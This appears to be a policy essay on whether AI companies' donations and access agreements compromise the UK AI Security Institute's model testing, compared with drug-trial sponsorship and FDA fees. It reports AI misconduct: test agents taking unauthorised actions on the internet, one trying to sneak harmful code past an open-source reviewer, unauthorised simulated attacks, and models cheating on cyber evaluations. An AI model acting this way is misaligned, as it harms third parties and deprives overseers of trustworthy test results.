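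Philanthropists have also helped people enter government, on a very small scale. Manifund lists two donations by Zhang for American researchers taking temporary posts in Britain: 13,000, probably dollars, for a doctoral student going to the institute's parent department, and 3,000 towards visa fees for someone joining the institute itself. It is unclear whether the money was his own or the Tactical Opportunities Fund's. Berger also hopes that regulators will eventually hire people whom foundations have trained. That would require governments to offer jobs attractive enough for those people to accept.

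Resolution chose not to join an AI company partly because "we might need to yell" if it finds that alignment is harder than the companies think. Coefficient's grant makes it easier to speak out, and the conditions on the last $52 million concern hiring and computing rather than findings. But Resolution may need the companies' permission to use their most advanced models, and it will need more money later, perhaps from donors who own shares in those companies. Irving also said he would continue to advise the UK institute, which tests the same companies' models.

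## Whether co-funding reaches the tests of the funders' own models

Co-funding would do the most harm if a government institute tested a company's model leniently because of a donation from the company. But any need for the company's money is probably the weakest pressure toward leniency, and the other pressures don't depend on a donation. The institute may need access to the company's models, its testers may have worked at the company or hope to work there, and officials may want to keep the company as a partner.

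### The need for money

OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project equals about 9 percent of the UK institute's planned core budget for 2026/27, and the grants go to outside researchers. If OpenAI had withdrawn its money after a harsh report, about a dozen research teams would have lost their funding, but the institute could still have paid all its testers. It is much less financially exposed than a regulator funded by fees from the firms it oversees.

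OpenAI also has less leverage over the institute now than when it made the gift. The institute has already awarded the grants, the second round, which another gift might have funded, never opened, and the Chancellor's extra £120 million is 21 times OpenAI's contribution.

The sum matters even less to OpenAI. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called the project's whole £27 million a "rounding error" beside the money going into AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's $7.5 million gift is less than a thousandth of one percent of that valuation. Given these figures, Quinn doubted that the companies and the government were taking the project seriously. A gift this small is also unlikely to buy leniency, since the institute could easily replace the money.

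The gift may do more damage to public trust. UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK's AI Security Institute* explains in its text that the money supports the Alignment Project. Someone who read only the headline would reasonably think OpenAI was paying the people who test its models.

### The need for access

In October 2025, an MP asked the government to assess the effect of making pre-release tests compulsory. Narayan began his answer by describing the institute's "voluntary collaboration" with developers. In June 2026, the government told Parliament that developers respected the institute and "that is why it has early access". If access depends on developers' respect, they can also withdraw that access.

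The institute depended on developers for access to their models before companies began donating to the Alignment Project. In May 2024, before the project existed, a committee of MPs expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get developers' future models, Research Professional News reported.

A company can affect a test result by limiting access to its model, without asking for changes to the report. The institute had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The model took a median of 15.4 hours to break into a simulated company network, compared with 42.6 hours for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. If a company opened a four-day testing period like this one three days late, testers would have only one day. With a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra,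 fewer than half of their runs would finish in that time, and they might report that the model usually failed.

The agreements that provide this access do not depend on donations. Google DeepMind does not back the Alignment Project, but it signed a research memorandum with the UK institute in December 2025. According to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the memorandum covers joint publications, shared research on topics such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, and access to the company's models, data and ideas. Isaac and Larter do not mention whether Google can review the institute's findings before publication. The British government also signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026.

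On the same day, the US centre agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that, under the new agreements, developers "may" supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which suggests that doing so is optional.

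AI companies can influence a government institute more by controlling access to their models than by funding it, mainly because nobody else can provide that access. The Treasury could quickly replace OpenAI's £5.6 million, but only OpenAI could provide GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

Companies have reasons not to restrict an institute's access in response to criticism. A government test helps a company show that it takes safety seriously, and a company that cut off its testers after a bad report would attract attention and perhaps legislation. OpenAI gave the institute its pre-release model in November even though the institute had published unflattering findings about two other OpenAI models in August and September. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would have allowed more than four days for testing if those reports had been less critical.

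### Staff who move between institutes and companies

The institute needs people who know how advanced models work, and many of them learned this at the companies. A tester who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy it. A former employee may also share the company's assumptions about which risks matter, even if they want nothing from it.

However, a severe and correct report may impress a future employer more than a gentle one, because safety researchers build their reputations by finding serious flaws and AI companies hire some of them to do that. In the most prominent recent departures, Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues left for the non-profit Resolution, not for a company whose models the institute tests.

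No public case connects a career move to a more lenient finding, but outsiders would struggle to discover one. The web page for the institute's December paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), credits a team but no individual authors, so readers cannot check whether any of them came from OpenAI or later went there. This pressure applies to Google as much as to OpenAI because it comes from a small labour market, not donations.

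### The wish to keep a partner

Officials can want a company's goodwill even when they don't need its money or its next model. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy called their support "invaluable", UKTN reported. A damaging report on an OpenAI model the following week would have been awkward for him. The institute's managers could have foreseen that and delayed such a report without being ordered to.

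Much of the institute's work also depends on companies continuing to invite it in. One of its teams tests the internal systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models, which an outsider could not otherwise reach. In 2025, the institute published research with Anthropic on how corrupted training data can compromise a model. Writing papers with a company gives testers colleagues there, which makes it harder to treat the company purely as a subject of testing.

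This pressure cannot stop a test, as a lack of access can. It is more likely to affect a report's tone, its timing, or the choice between publishing a problem and fixing it privately. A donation can add to the pressure by giving officials another joint project to protect. This seems the most plausible way for OpenAI's £5.6 million to affect a test, but Google's research memorandum could create the same pressure without costing Google any money.

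### What the UK institute has published about backers and other firms

If the AI Security Institute were protecting its donors, it would probably have published little that embarrassed them. The table lists its main findings on named models since July 2025, when the Alignment Project began. The findings come from the institute's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, and from the December report. The last column distinguishes dangerous abilities from misconduct, meaning actions the testers had not authorised.

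| Published | Developer and model | Backer? | Main result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Opus 4.5 | Yes | Results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Nothing alarming in the institute's summary |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | First model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network | High: dangerous ability |
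| About 1 May 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Yes | Second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations | High: dangerous ability |
| July 2026 | Chinese developers: Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | No | Behind the leading American models in cyber ability | Moderate: dangerous ability |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5; OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations | Very high: misconduct outside a simulation |
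| September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Yes | More unauthorised attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models | High: misconduct in a simulation |
| October 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Investigation of why the model behaved as it did in the August case | Very high: the same misconduct |
| December 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | Broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run | Very high: dangerous ability |
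| None | Microsoft and Amazon | Yes | No post on a named model | None |
| None | Google, Meta and xAI | No | No post on a named model | None |

The institute's most serious published findings are about the two tested firms that supported it most visibly. That rules out a simple bargain in which a company pays and the institute withholds damaging findings. However, some findings are stronger evidence of its independence than others, because they are more damaging to a donor.

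#### The August incident

In late July 2026, the AI Security Institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. AI agents working on a hacking exercise had taken unauthorised action on the open internet. The worst of these actions was one agent's attempt to slip harmful code into open-source software by misleading the project's reviewer, who turned the code down. The institute's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm.

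The testers had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. The institute did not name those five in its main account. If any of them came from Google, Meta or xAI, the exercise would allow a rare direct comparison between donors and other firms.

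The institute named both companies at once, although the episode embarrassed it too. It admitted that it had misconfigured some tasks, left internet access open, and lacked a system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran. In reply, Anthropic told Axios that the case showed the need for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely, which drew attention to the test as well as the model (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The institute accepted part of that argument but still faulted the model, because some agents had misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to finish the task properly.

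Still, the institute could hardly have kept the case quiet, because it had to warn GitHub, the software platform involved, and contact other people the agents had targeted. Axios also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed similar behaviour by their own models in the previous month. The institute was right to name them, but doing so took less courage because others already knew.

The September finding is better evidence of independence. It came from the institute's own simulations, so no outside victim could have revealed it if the institute had not published it. Seven months after OpenAI became the project's largest known corporate cash donor, the institute chose to publish that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models, a comparison from which OpenAI had little to gain.

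#### The December test

For its hardest test so far, the institute spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network, or "range". Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no weaknesses planted for a model to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

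The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Constantin noted that a misconfiguration also affected the exercise. Even so, the institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its "Critical" level for cyber ability. OpenAI uses that label for a model that can, for example, carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

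The result is alarming, but it is little evidence of whether the institute is willing to contradict a donor. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, about two weeks before the institute published, so the finding confirmed the company's own assessment. It may also have helped OpenAI commercially, because some customers want a model with strong cyber skills to defend their networks. The institute would have shown more independence if it had publicly disagreed with an OpenAI claim that the model was safe.

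The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's models only. It promises tests of other companies' models "in the future", so readers do not yet know whether a Google or Anthropic model would do as well.

#### No named findings on Google

Google, which has paid nothing into the Alignment Project, is the obvious company to compare with the donors. The institute's list of posts includes none devoted to a Google model, though the institute has had the opportunity to write one. In January 2026, Narayan was asked a question that included the claim that Google had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and he did not dispute it. Isaac and Larter wrote that Google had worked with the institute since November 2023 on testing Google's most capable models. Without such a post, Google has received gentler public treatment than the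 donors.

The institute may have good reasons for this. It seems to publish separate reports when a model does something new. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the two Astra models all did, but Gemini 3 may not have. Google's agreement may restrict publication, or Google may prefer to report the results itself. Posts that cover several models may also include Google's without mentioning them in the title or summary.

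Four of the seven large American firms in the table are backers. The institute has published findings on named models from two of the seven, both backers. If it had picked two firms at random, both would have been backers 29 percent of the time, so the pattern could easily be chance. The institute also published its first detailed reports on named models, covering Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in November and December 2024, before the donations. Companies that already worked closely with the institute may have been the most likely to support its grant program later.

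The institute has become more open about individual companies since it began. In May 2024, it published results for five models identified only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). It became more willing to name companies while some of them were giving money, which does not suggest that the money silenced it. It might have become even more open without the donations, but nothing in its publications points to that.

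### What the US centre publishes

The US centre's public evaluations have mostly examined foreign models. It tested two American models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jointly with the UK institute in late 2024, but two later reports used American models only for comparison. In September 2025, it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American models in performance and security. In July 2026, it and the UK institute reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

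| | Named American models | Named Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025, as the US AI Safety Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, tested before release | None among its joint reports with the UK |
| Since June 2025 | None among its joint reports with the UK | DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3 |

Access to the models explains more of this difference than the US consortium's $1,000 fee, which is too small to account for it. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the centre did not need the developers' permission and did not risk losing future access. An American company that lends an unreleased model can ask for confidentiality in return.

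Politics explains the difference at least as well. The Trump administration has told the centre to defend American technology against foreign regulation, and a report that Chinese models are weaker or less secure also serves that goal. The centre has also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Chris Fall, the centre's director, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential", but the centre could be independent of companies without being independent of the president.

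The Chinese models may really have been worse. The UK institute, which belongs to a different government and has different donors, reached the same view of Kimi K3 in its joint test with the centre. In separate work, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. An institute that wanted to please American firms would not have drawn attention to their shrinking lead.

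British politics has also shaped the UK institute's output. Most of the findings in the table concern hacking, and ministers had chosen security as the institute's focus before any company joined the Alignment Project. In February 2025, the then technology secretary told a parliamentary committee that the institute's new name reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons (Kyle, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic may be happy with that focus, but they did not need to pay the institute to adopt it.

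### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when a public body starts to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Araujo and colleagues described two versions of this worry about AI institutes. In one, officials who work closely with companies become reluctant to hold them to account, especially when the companies wrote the voluntary commitments the officials are checking. In the other, the institute stays honest, but its friendly arrangement with industry leads politicians to think they do not need a law.

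Araujo and colleagues replied that an institute can limit the danger by being transparent, sticking to research, and leaving regulation to other agencies. Without the power to fine companies, an institute cannot favor them by waiving fines. But the other agencies still need facts, and an institute that softened its findings would mislead them. Separating research from regulation also leaves the institute without the legal power to demand a model, which is why it depends on companies for access.

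Some evidence from Britain supports the second version of the worry. When an MP asked about compulsory testing, the minister pointed to the voluntary system. He presumably believes that system works well enough to make a law unnecessary, and he may be right. But every successful voluntary test also gives companies an argument against a law that would take away their control over access, so a company could benefit without getting any findings changed.

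Matt Davies, Andrew Strait and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a different criticism in 2024, which Araujo and colleagues summarise. They argued that companies can game safety tests and that testing a model in isolation reveals too little about its effects in use. The first point has since gained some support from the UK institute, which reported in July 2026 that the models themselves had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. If so, even a completely independent tester could publish a result that is too favourable to a company.

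The institutes have answered criticism mainly by stressing the quality of their science. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, called its first report on AI trends the "most robust public evidence from a government body so far", according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The report found that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they examined, and that protection varied between companies. Leung may well be right about the report's quality, but that does not answer the concern about capture, because an institute can measure everything correctly and still choose not to publish a result.

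Parliament could ask about such results, but at least one of its committees has had trouble arranging to meet the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that his committee had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for a response, and was then offered a date when MPs would be away. His inquiry concerned AI and the future of work, not donations. The delay may have been ordinary disorganisation, especially as the institute was dealing with the August incident. It still matters for independence, because a committee of MPs is one of the few outside bodies with the standing to question the institute about what it does not publish.

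### What the published findings cannot show

The public sees only some of the institute's tests. In April 2026, Narayan said it had tested more than 30 models, the same figure he had given the previous October. By then, six models had appeared by name in the titles or summaries of its evaluation posts, five from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Other models may appear inside longer reports, but without a complete list of the tests, outsiders cannot calculate how often the institute publishes a bad result.

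In January 2026, Narayan, answering for the government, would not tell an MP whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models. Asked in February whether the institute had assessed xAI's Grok before its launch, he again declined to give a "running commentary" (Narayan 2026, *Grok*). He gave much the same answer in March, and each time he cited commercial and security concerns.

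The security concern is reasonable, since publishing a working way around a model's safeguards would help criminals before the company could fix it. Narayan also said the institute works with companies to repair the weaknesses it finds. But the government could confirm that a test took place without describing any weakness. The commercial concern is harder to accept from a body whose value depends on its independence. That concern applies as much to xAI, which does not back the Alignment Project, as to OpenAI, which does, so the secrecy does not look like a favour to donors.

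This secrecy could hide favorable treatment of a donor. Suppose testers find ten serious problems in a donor's models and ten in a rival's, and the institute publishes seven of the donor's and nine of the rival's. It has withheld three times as many of the donor's problems as the rival's. Readers who see seven damaging reports about the donor can conclude that its money has not silenced the institute, but they cannot tell that the institute treated the donor more leniently than the rival.

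Tests that never happened are even harder to count than withheld results. A company might offer a model too late, or the institute might avoid a subject because it expects a refusal. The wording of a report could also change after the company sees a draft. The company may legitimately correct a factual error or remove a trade secret, but it might also persuade the institute to write "in some runs" instead of "in a fifth of runs". Both phrases would be true of Mythos 5 in August. The institute used neither as its headline figure, and readers cannot tell whether anyone outside the institute commented on the draft.

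The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. To isolate the effect of donations, a researcher would need published results from all of the same tests on similar models from donors and other firms. The institute has probably collected suitable data. In one earlier exercise, it recorded 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models or make them do something harmful, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4 percent) succeeded, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute*. If the institute named the developers, outsiders could compare each company's figures with what the institute later wrote about it.

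## What research on sponsorship shows about results and agendas

The AI institutes' published tests lack a comparison group for studying the effects of sponsorship, but medicine has one. Drug companies have funded thousands of trials of their own products, and researchers have spent decades comparing them with trials of similar products funded by others. Studies of food, tobacco and computing add evidence about which questions companies prefer to fund. The US drug regulator is an example of a public agency that companies pay directly.

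### Trials that the manufacturer pays for

The best-known comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It reviewed 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

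The reviewers expressed each gap as a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with some feature, such as a favourable result, divided by the share of other studies with that feature. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

| Feature | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
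| The product's benefits look favourable | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| The conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| The product's harms look favourable | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| The conclusions agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) mistakenly gives this result as "about 30 times more likely" instead of about 30 percent more likely. Cochrane rated the evidence on benefits as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The four papers on harms are too few to settle whether sponsored studies play down side effects.

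The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, whether they lost track of patients, or whether they reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

Standard quality checks miss the gap because they assess whether researchers ran a trial properly, not whether the comparison was fair. For example, a company can test its drug against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the best existing treatment. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Researchers can also describe mixed results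 generously, which would fit Cochrane's finding that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies.

Cochrane concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings, but a comparison of this kind cannot establish cause. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, so some of the gap could come from better drugs.

### The same drugs with different funders

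Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of exactly the same drugs, so a sponsor's choice of drug or rival couldn't explain differences in the results. For example, Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials that tested its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. In three trials of the same two drugs with other funding, Effexor did better in one.

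The full analysis covered 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective, relative to the other treatments in its trial, when its manufacturer was involved. It was also 73 percent more likely to appear to be the best treatment. Oostrom confirmed that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs for comparison, but the 49 percent figure excludes both effects.

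Most of the gap came from which trials were published. Trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Trial length, doses and the kinds of patients explained very little. Suppose a company runs ten honest trials of a drug that is no better than its rival, and the drug comes out ahead in five. If the company publishes those five and only two of the others, readers will see the drug win five trials out of seven.

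Internal documents show that some company-sponsored trials go unpublished. Lisa Bero, a Cochrane reviewer, told the National Academies that seven of 19 company-sponsored trials of gabapentin for nerve pain were never published.

Oostrom's study covers only psychiatric drugs, and its result for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Companies may also have designed their trials differently in ways the data did not record. The study is still much better evidence of causation than a simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored studies.

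### When a company pays only part of the cost

Two studies suggest that trials funded by companies together with others have less favourable results than trials funded by companies alone. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials that industry funded alone (92 percent) and in 85 of 106 that it co-funded (80 percent). *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017) also found more favourable outcomes in company-funded trials than in trials with non-profit or mixed funding.

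The 2017 study linked the difference mainly to surrogate endpoints. These are quick measurements, such as a cholesterol level, that stand in for the outcome patients care about, such as a heart attack. A drug can improve the measurement without preventing the heart attack, so the choice of endpoint can make a product look better even if every number is correct.

A public or charitable partner may insist on harder tests, which would explain both findings. But such partners may also choose to join trials whose outcome is less certain, and the results would then look less favourable even if the partner did not change how the trial was run. An 80 percent success rate is still very high, although the most cited trials probably include unusually many successes regardless of who paid.

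Industry money doesn't always produce more flattering results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger estimated benefits in those without industry sponsorship. One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs an accurate answer from its animal experiments. However, the written conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 studies with industry sponsorship and 21 of 28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Funding has no effect on clinical outcomes of total joint arthroplasty* reports that funding made no difference to results for new joint-replacement technologies.

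### Which questions companies fund

There is plenty of evidence on how sponsorship affects research agendas, but the effect is harder to measure than the effect on results. Alice Fabbri of the University of Sydney and colleagues searched for studies, in any field, of how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research questions, and found 36. Nineteen counted research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour "products, processes or activities that can be commercialised", in the University of Sydney's (2018) summary. Another seven drew on companies' internal documents, which described strategies for reshaping whole fields by funding topics that supported the industry's legal and political positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsorship could influence their priorities.

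Fabbri's team did a scoping review, which maps the existing research without combining it into one number. There is therefore no figure for sponsorship's effect on research agendas comparable to Cochrane's 1.27, though individual studies do give figures. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40 percent of research projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with lack of exercise and 10 percent with highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, and the studies may all have been sound, but the companies sponsored more research on a cause of obesity unrelated to their products than on highly processed food.

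The Center for Indoor Air Research, a fund that five tobacco companies shared, is a warning for any grant program with several corporate backers. Bero told the National Academies that most of its projects were peer reviewed, and that none of these focused on secondhand smoke. They covered subjects such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air. The fund also paid for projects without peer review, which did focus on secondhand smoke and appeared in court cases. Peer reviewers can judge the quality of a project, but they aren't asked why a fund's reviewed projects leave out a topic.

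The tobacco companies competed for customers but shared an interest in avoiding that topic. AI companies are in a similar position. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably disagree about research comparing their models, so having both as backers offers some protection against a bias towards either, but none against a bias they share, such as one against research on whether governments should keep the most advanced models off the market.

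Some researchers dispute that industry money has skewed academic agendas much. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites studies on both sides and points out that many rely on interviews, in which researchers may overlook influences on their own choices. Counting company-funded projects is also limited, because it does not show what happened to the field as a whole. If public funders respond to a wave of company-funded exercise studies by paying for more research on sugar, the overall balance may hardly change.

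### A regulator that charges the companies it judges

Taxpayers alone paid for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs until 1992, when Congress let the agency charge drug companies user fees. The fee for one application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency doctors. Fees now pay for almost half of the FDA's budget and roughly two thirds of its work on human drugs.

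FDA drug reviews became much faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) examined all 1,355 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022. The median review took 26.6 months before the fee law and 9.9 months after another major law in 2012. The share of applications approved also rose, from 60 percent in the early 1990s to 80 percent by 2000, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*.

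Faster reviews were the intended result, since Congress created the fees to pay for them. The agency also sets out its plans for each new round of fees in a commitment letter. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes one letter that promised new kinds of meetings with companies and more than 200 extra staff for product reviews, and was welcomed by industry. The fees therefore affect the regulator's agenda, but anyone can read what the agency promised in return for the money, which isn't possible for most contributions to the Alignment Project.

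Whether the fees also made the FDA more lenient is much harder to establish. Lower standards could explain the faster reviews and additional approvals, but so could more reviewers and better applications from companies. Other rules changed in the same years. Six weeks after the fee law, the FDA created a route for approving drugs for serious diseases based on surrogate endpoints. The 2012 law removed a requirement that some fast-tracked drugs offer a benefit over existing treatments. The types of drugs changed too, with cancer and immune-system treatments growing from 9 percent of approvals before the fees to 36 percent after 2012.

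Safety problems after approval would be a better test of leniency, but researchers disagree about those as well. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the pattern is real, it is more direct evidence about the deadlines than about the source of the money, because Congress could have set the same deadlines and paid for the reviews with taxes.

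### Company money in computing research

Research on technology companies' influence has documented many financial ties but measured very little of their effect. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for awards or grants from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

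| Professors | Total | Received company funding | Did not | Unknown | Funded share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Work on AI | 135 | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Published on AI ethics | 49 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The true share of the whole group with company funding could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of the 118 professors whose funding is unknown had it, to 73 percent, if all of them did. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs at the companies and funding for graduate study, the share rose to 84 percent of known cases, and to 32 of 33 among those who had published on ethics.

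They stressed the high figure for ethics researchers, but the figure for AI researchers in general is the same, so the companies may fund AI research heavily without singling out their critics. The counts also do not show whether funded professors wrote anything different from unfunded ones. The paper argues that they probably did, by analogy with tobacco, but acknowledges that it cannot prove the companies intended any influence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite the same counts, so their paper does not confirm them independently. They also argue that gaps in research can help an industry, because companies can oppose a law on the grounds that nobody has shown any harm.

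Researchers can depend on companies for more than money. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language technology. Of these, 87 used a pre-trained model, one that someone else had already trained on a large body of text, and companies had made nearly all of those models. Industry accounted for 13.3 percent of the field's publications that year, but more than three times that share of the sampled papers' most important citations.

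That ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Industry's share of the citations looks much less surprising given that 44 of the 100 sampled papers had an author from industry. Aitken and colleagues say their work does not prove capture. It does show that a researcher with no company grant may still need a company's product to do their work, which is also true of many Alignment Project researchers.

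*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) goes further, but it is mostly an argument built on examples. Its one new count compares more than 1,000 people whom Meta says it has funded with 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge Meta funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues take the gap as a sign that researchers often fail to disclose funding. This is weak evidence because it compares people with papers, and some of those people may have published nothing relevant.

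The examples from Bak-Coleman and colleagues are more persuasive. Meta and outside academics studied the 2020 US election and estimated that leaving the company's platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent, but they treated the result as not significant after a strict statistical correction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the result would have met the looser thresholds Meta had used in its own studies of the platform's benefits. Both thresholds are defensible, but using the loose one for benefits and the strict one for harms makes a product look better than it is.

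They also describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose methods or interests already suit it and then leaves them alone. The researchers stay honest, but the funding helps them publish more, win promotion and eventually review other people's work. A funder of the Alignment Project could have this effect by choosing among proposals that independent experts had already approved, even if it kept a promise not to interfere with the research.

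### How far the findings apply to AI institutes

The cases differ in four ways that affect how much they can tell us about AI institutes.

| Case | Who receives company money | Do they study the sponsor's product? | Who shares the cost | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | The people running the trial | Yes | Often nobody else | Often not, if unfavourable |
| FDA drug reviews | The regulator | Yes | All applicants, and taxpayers | Approvals are |
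| University computing research | Professors and students | Sometimes | Varies | Usually, unless the company controls the data |
| Alignment Project | Outside researchers | Occasionally | 16 backers in total, but perhaps only one per grant | Depends on the grant's terms |
| US consortium | NIST | No, it works on methods | About 280 members | Some documents, but no meeting records |
| UK institute's model tests | Nobody | Yes | Taxpayers | Only some |

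No row matches the drug trials in every respect. The UK institute's tests resemble the trials in what they study, but companies do not pay for the tests and the institute decides what to publish, so it would be wrong to apply Oostrom's 49 percent to a report on an OpenAI model. Her explanation for the figure, selective publication, is more relevant because the institute does not publish all of its tests, and this can mislead readers even when every test is honest.

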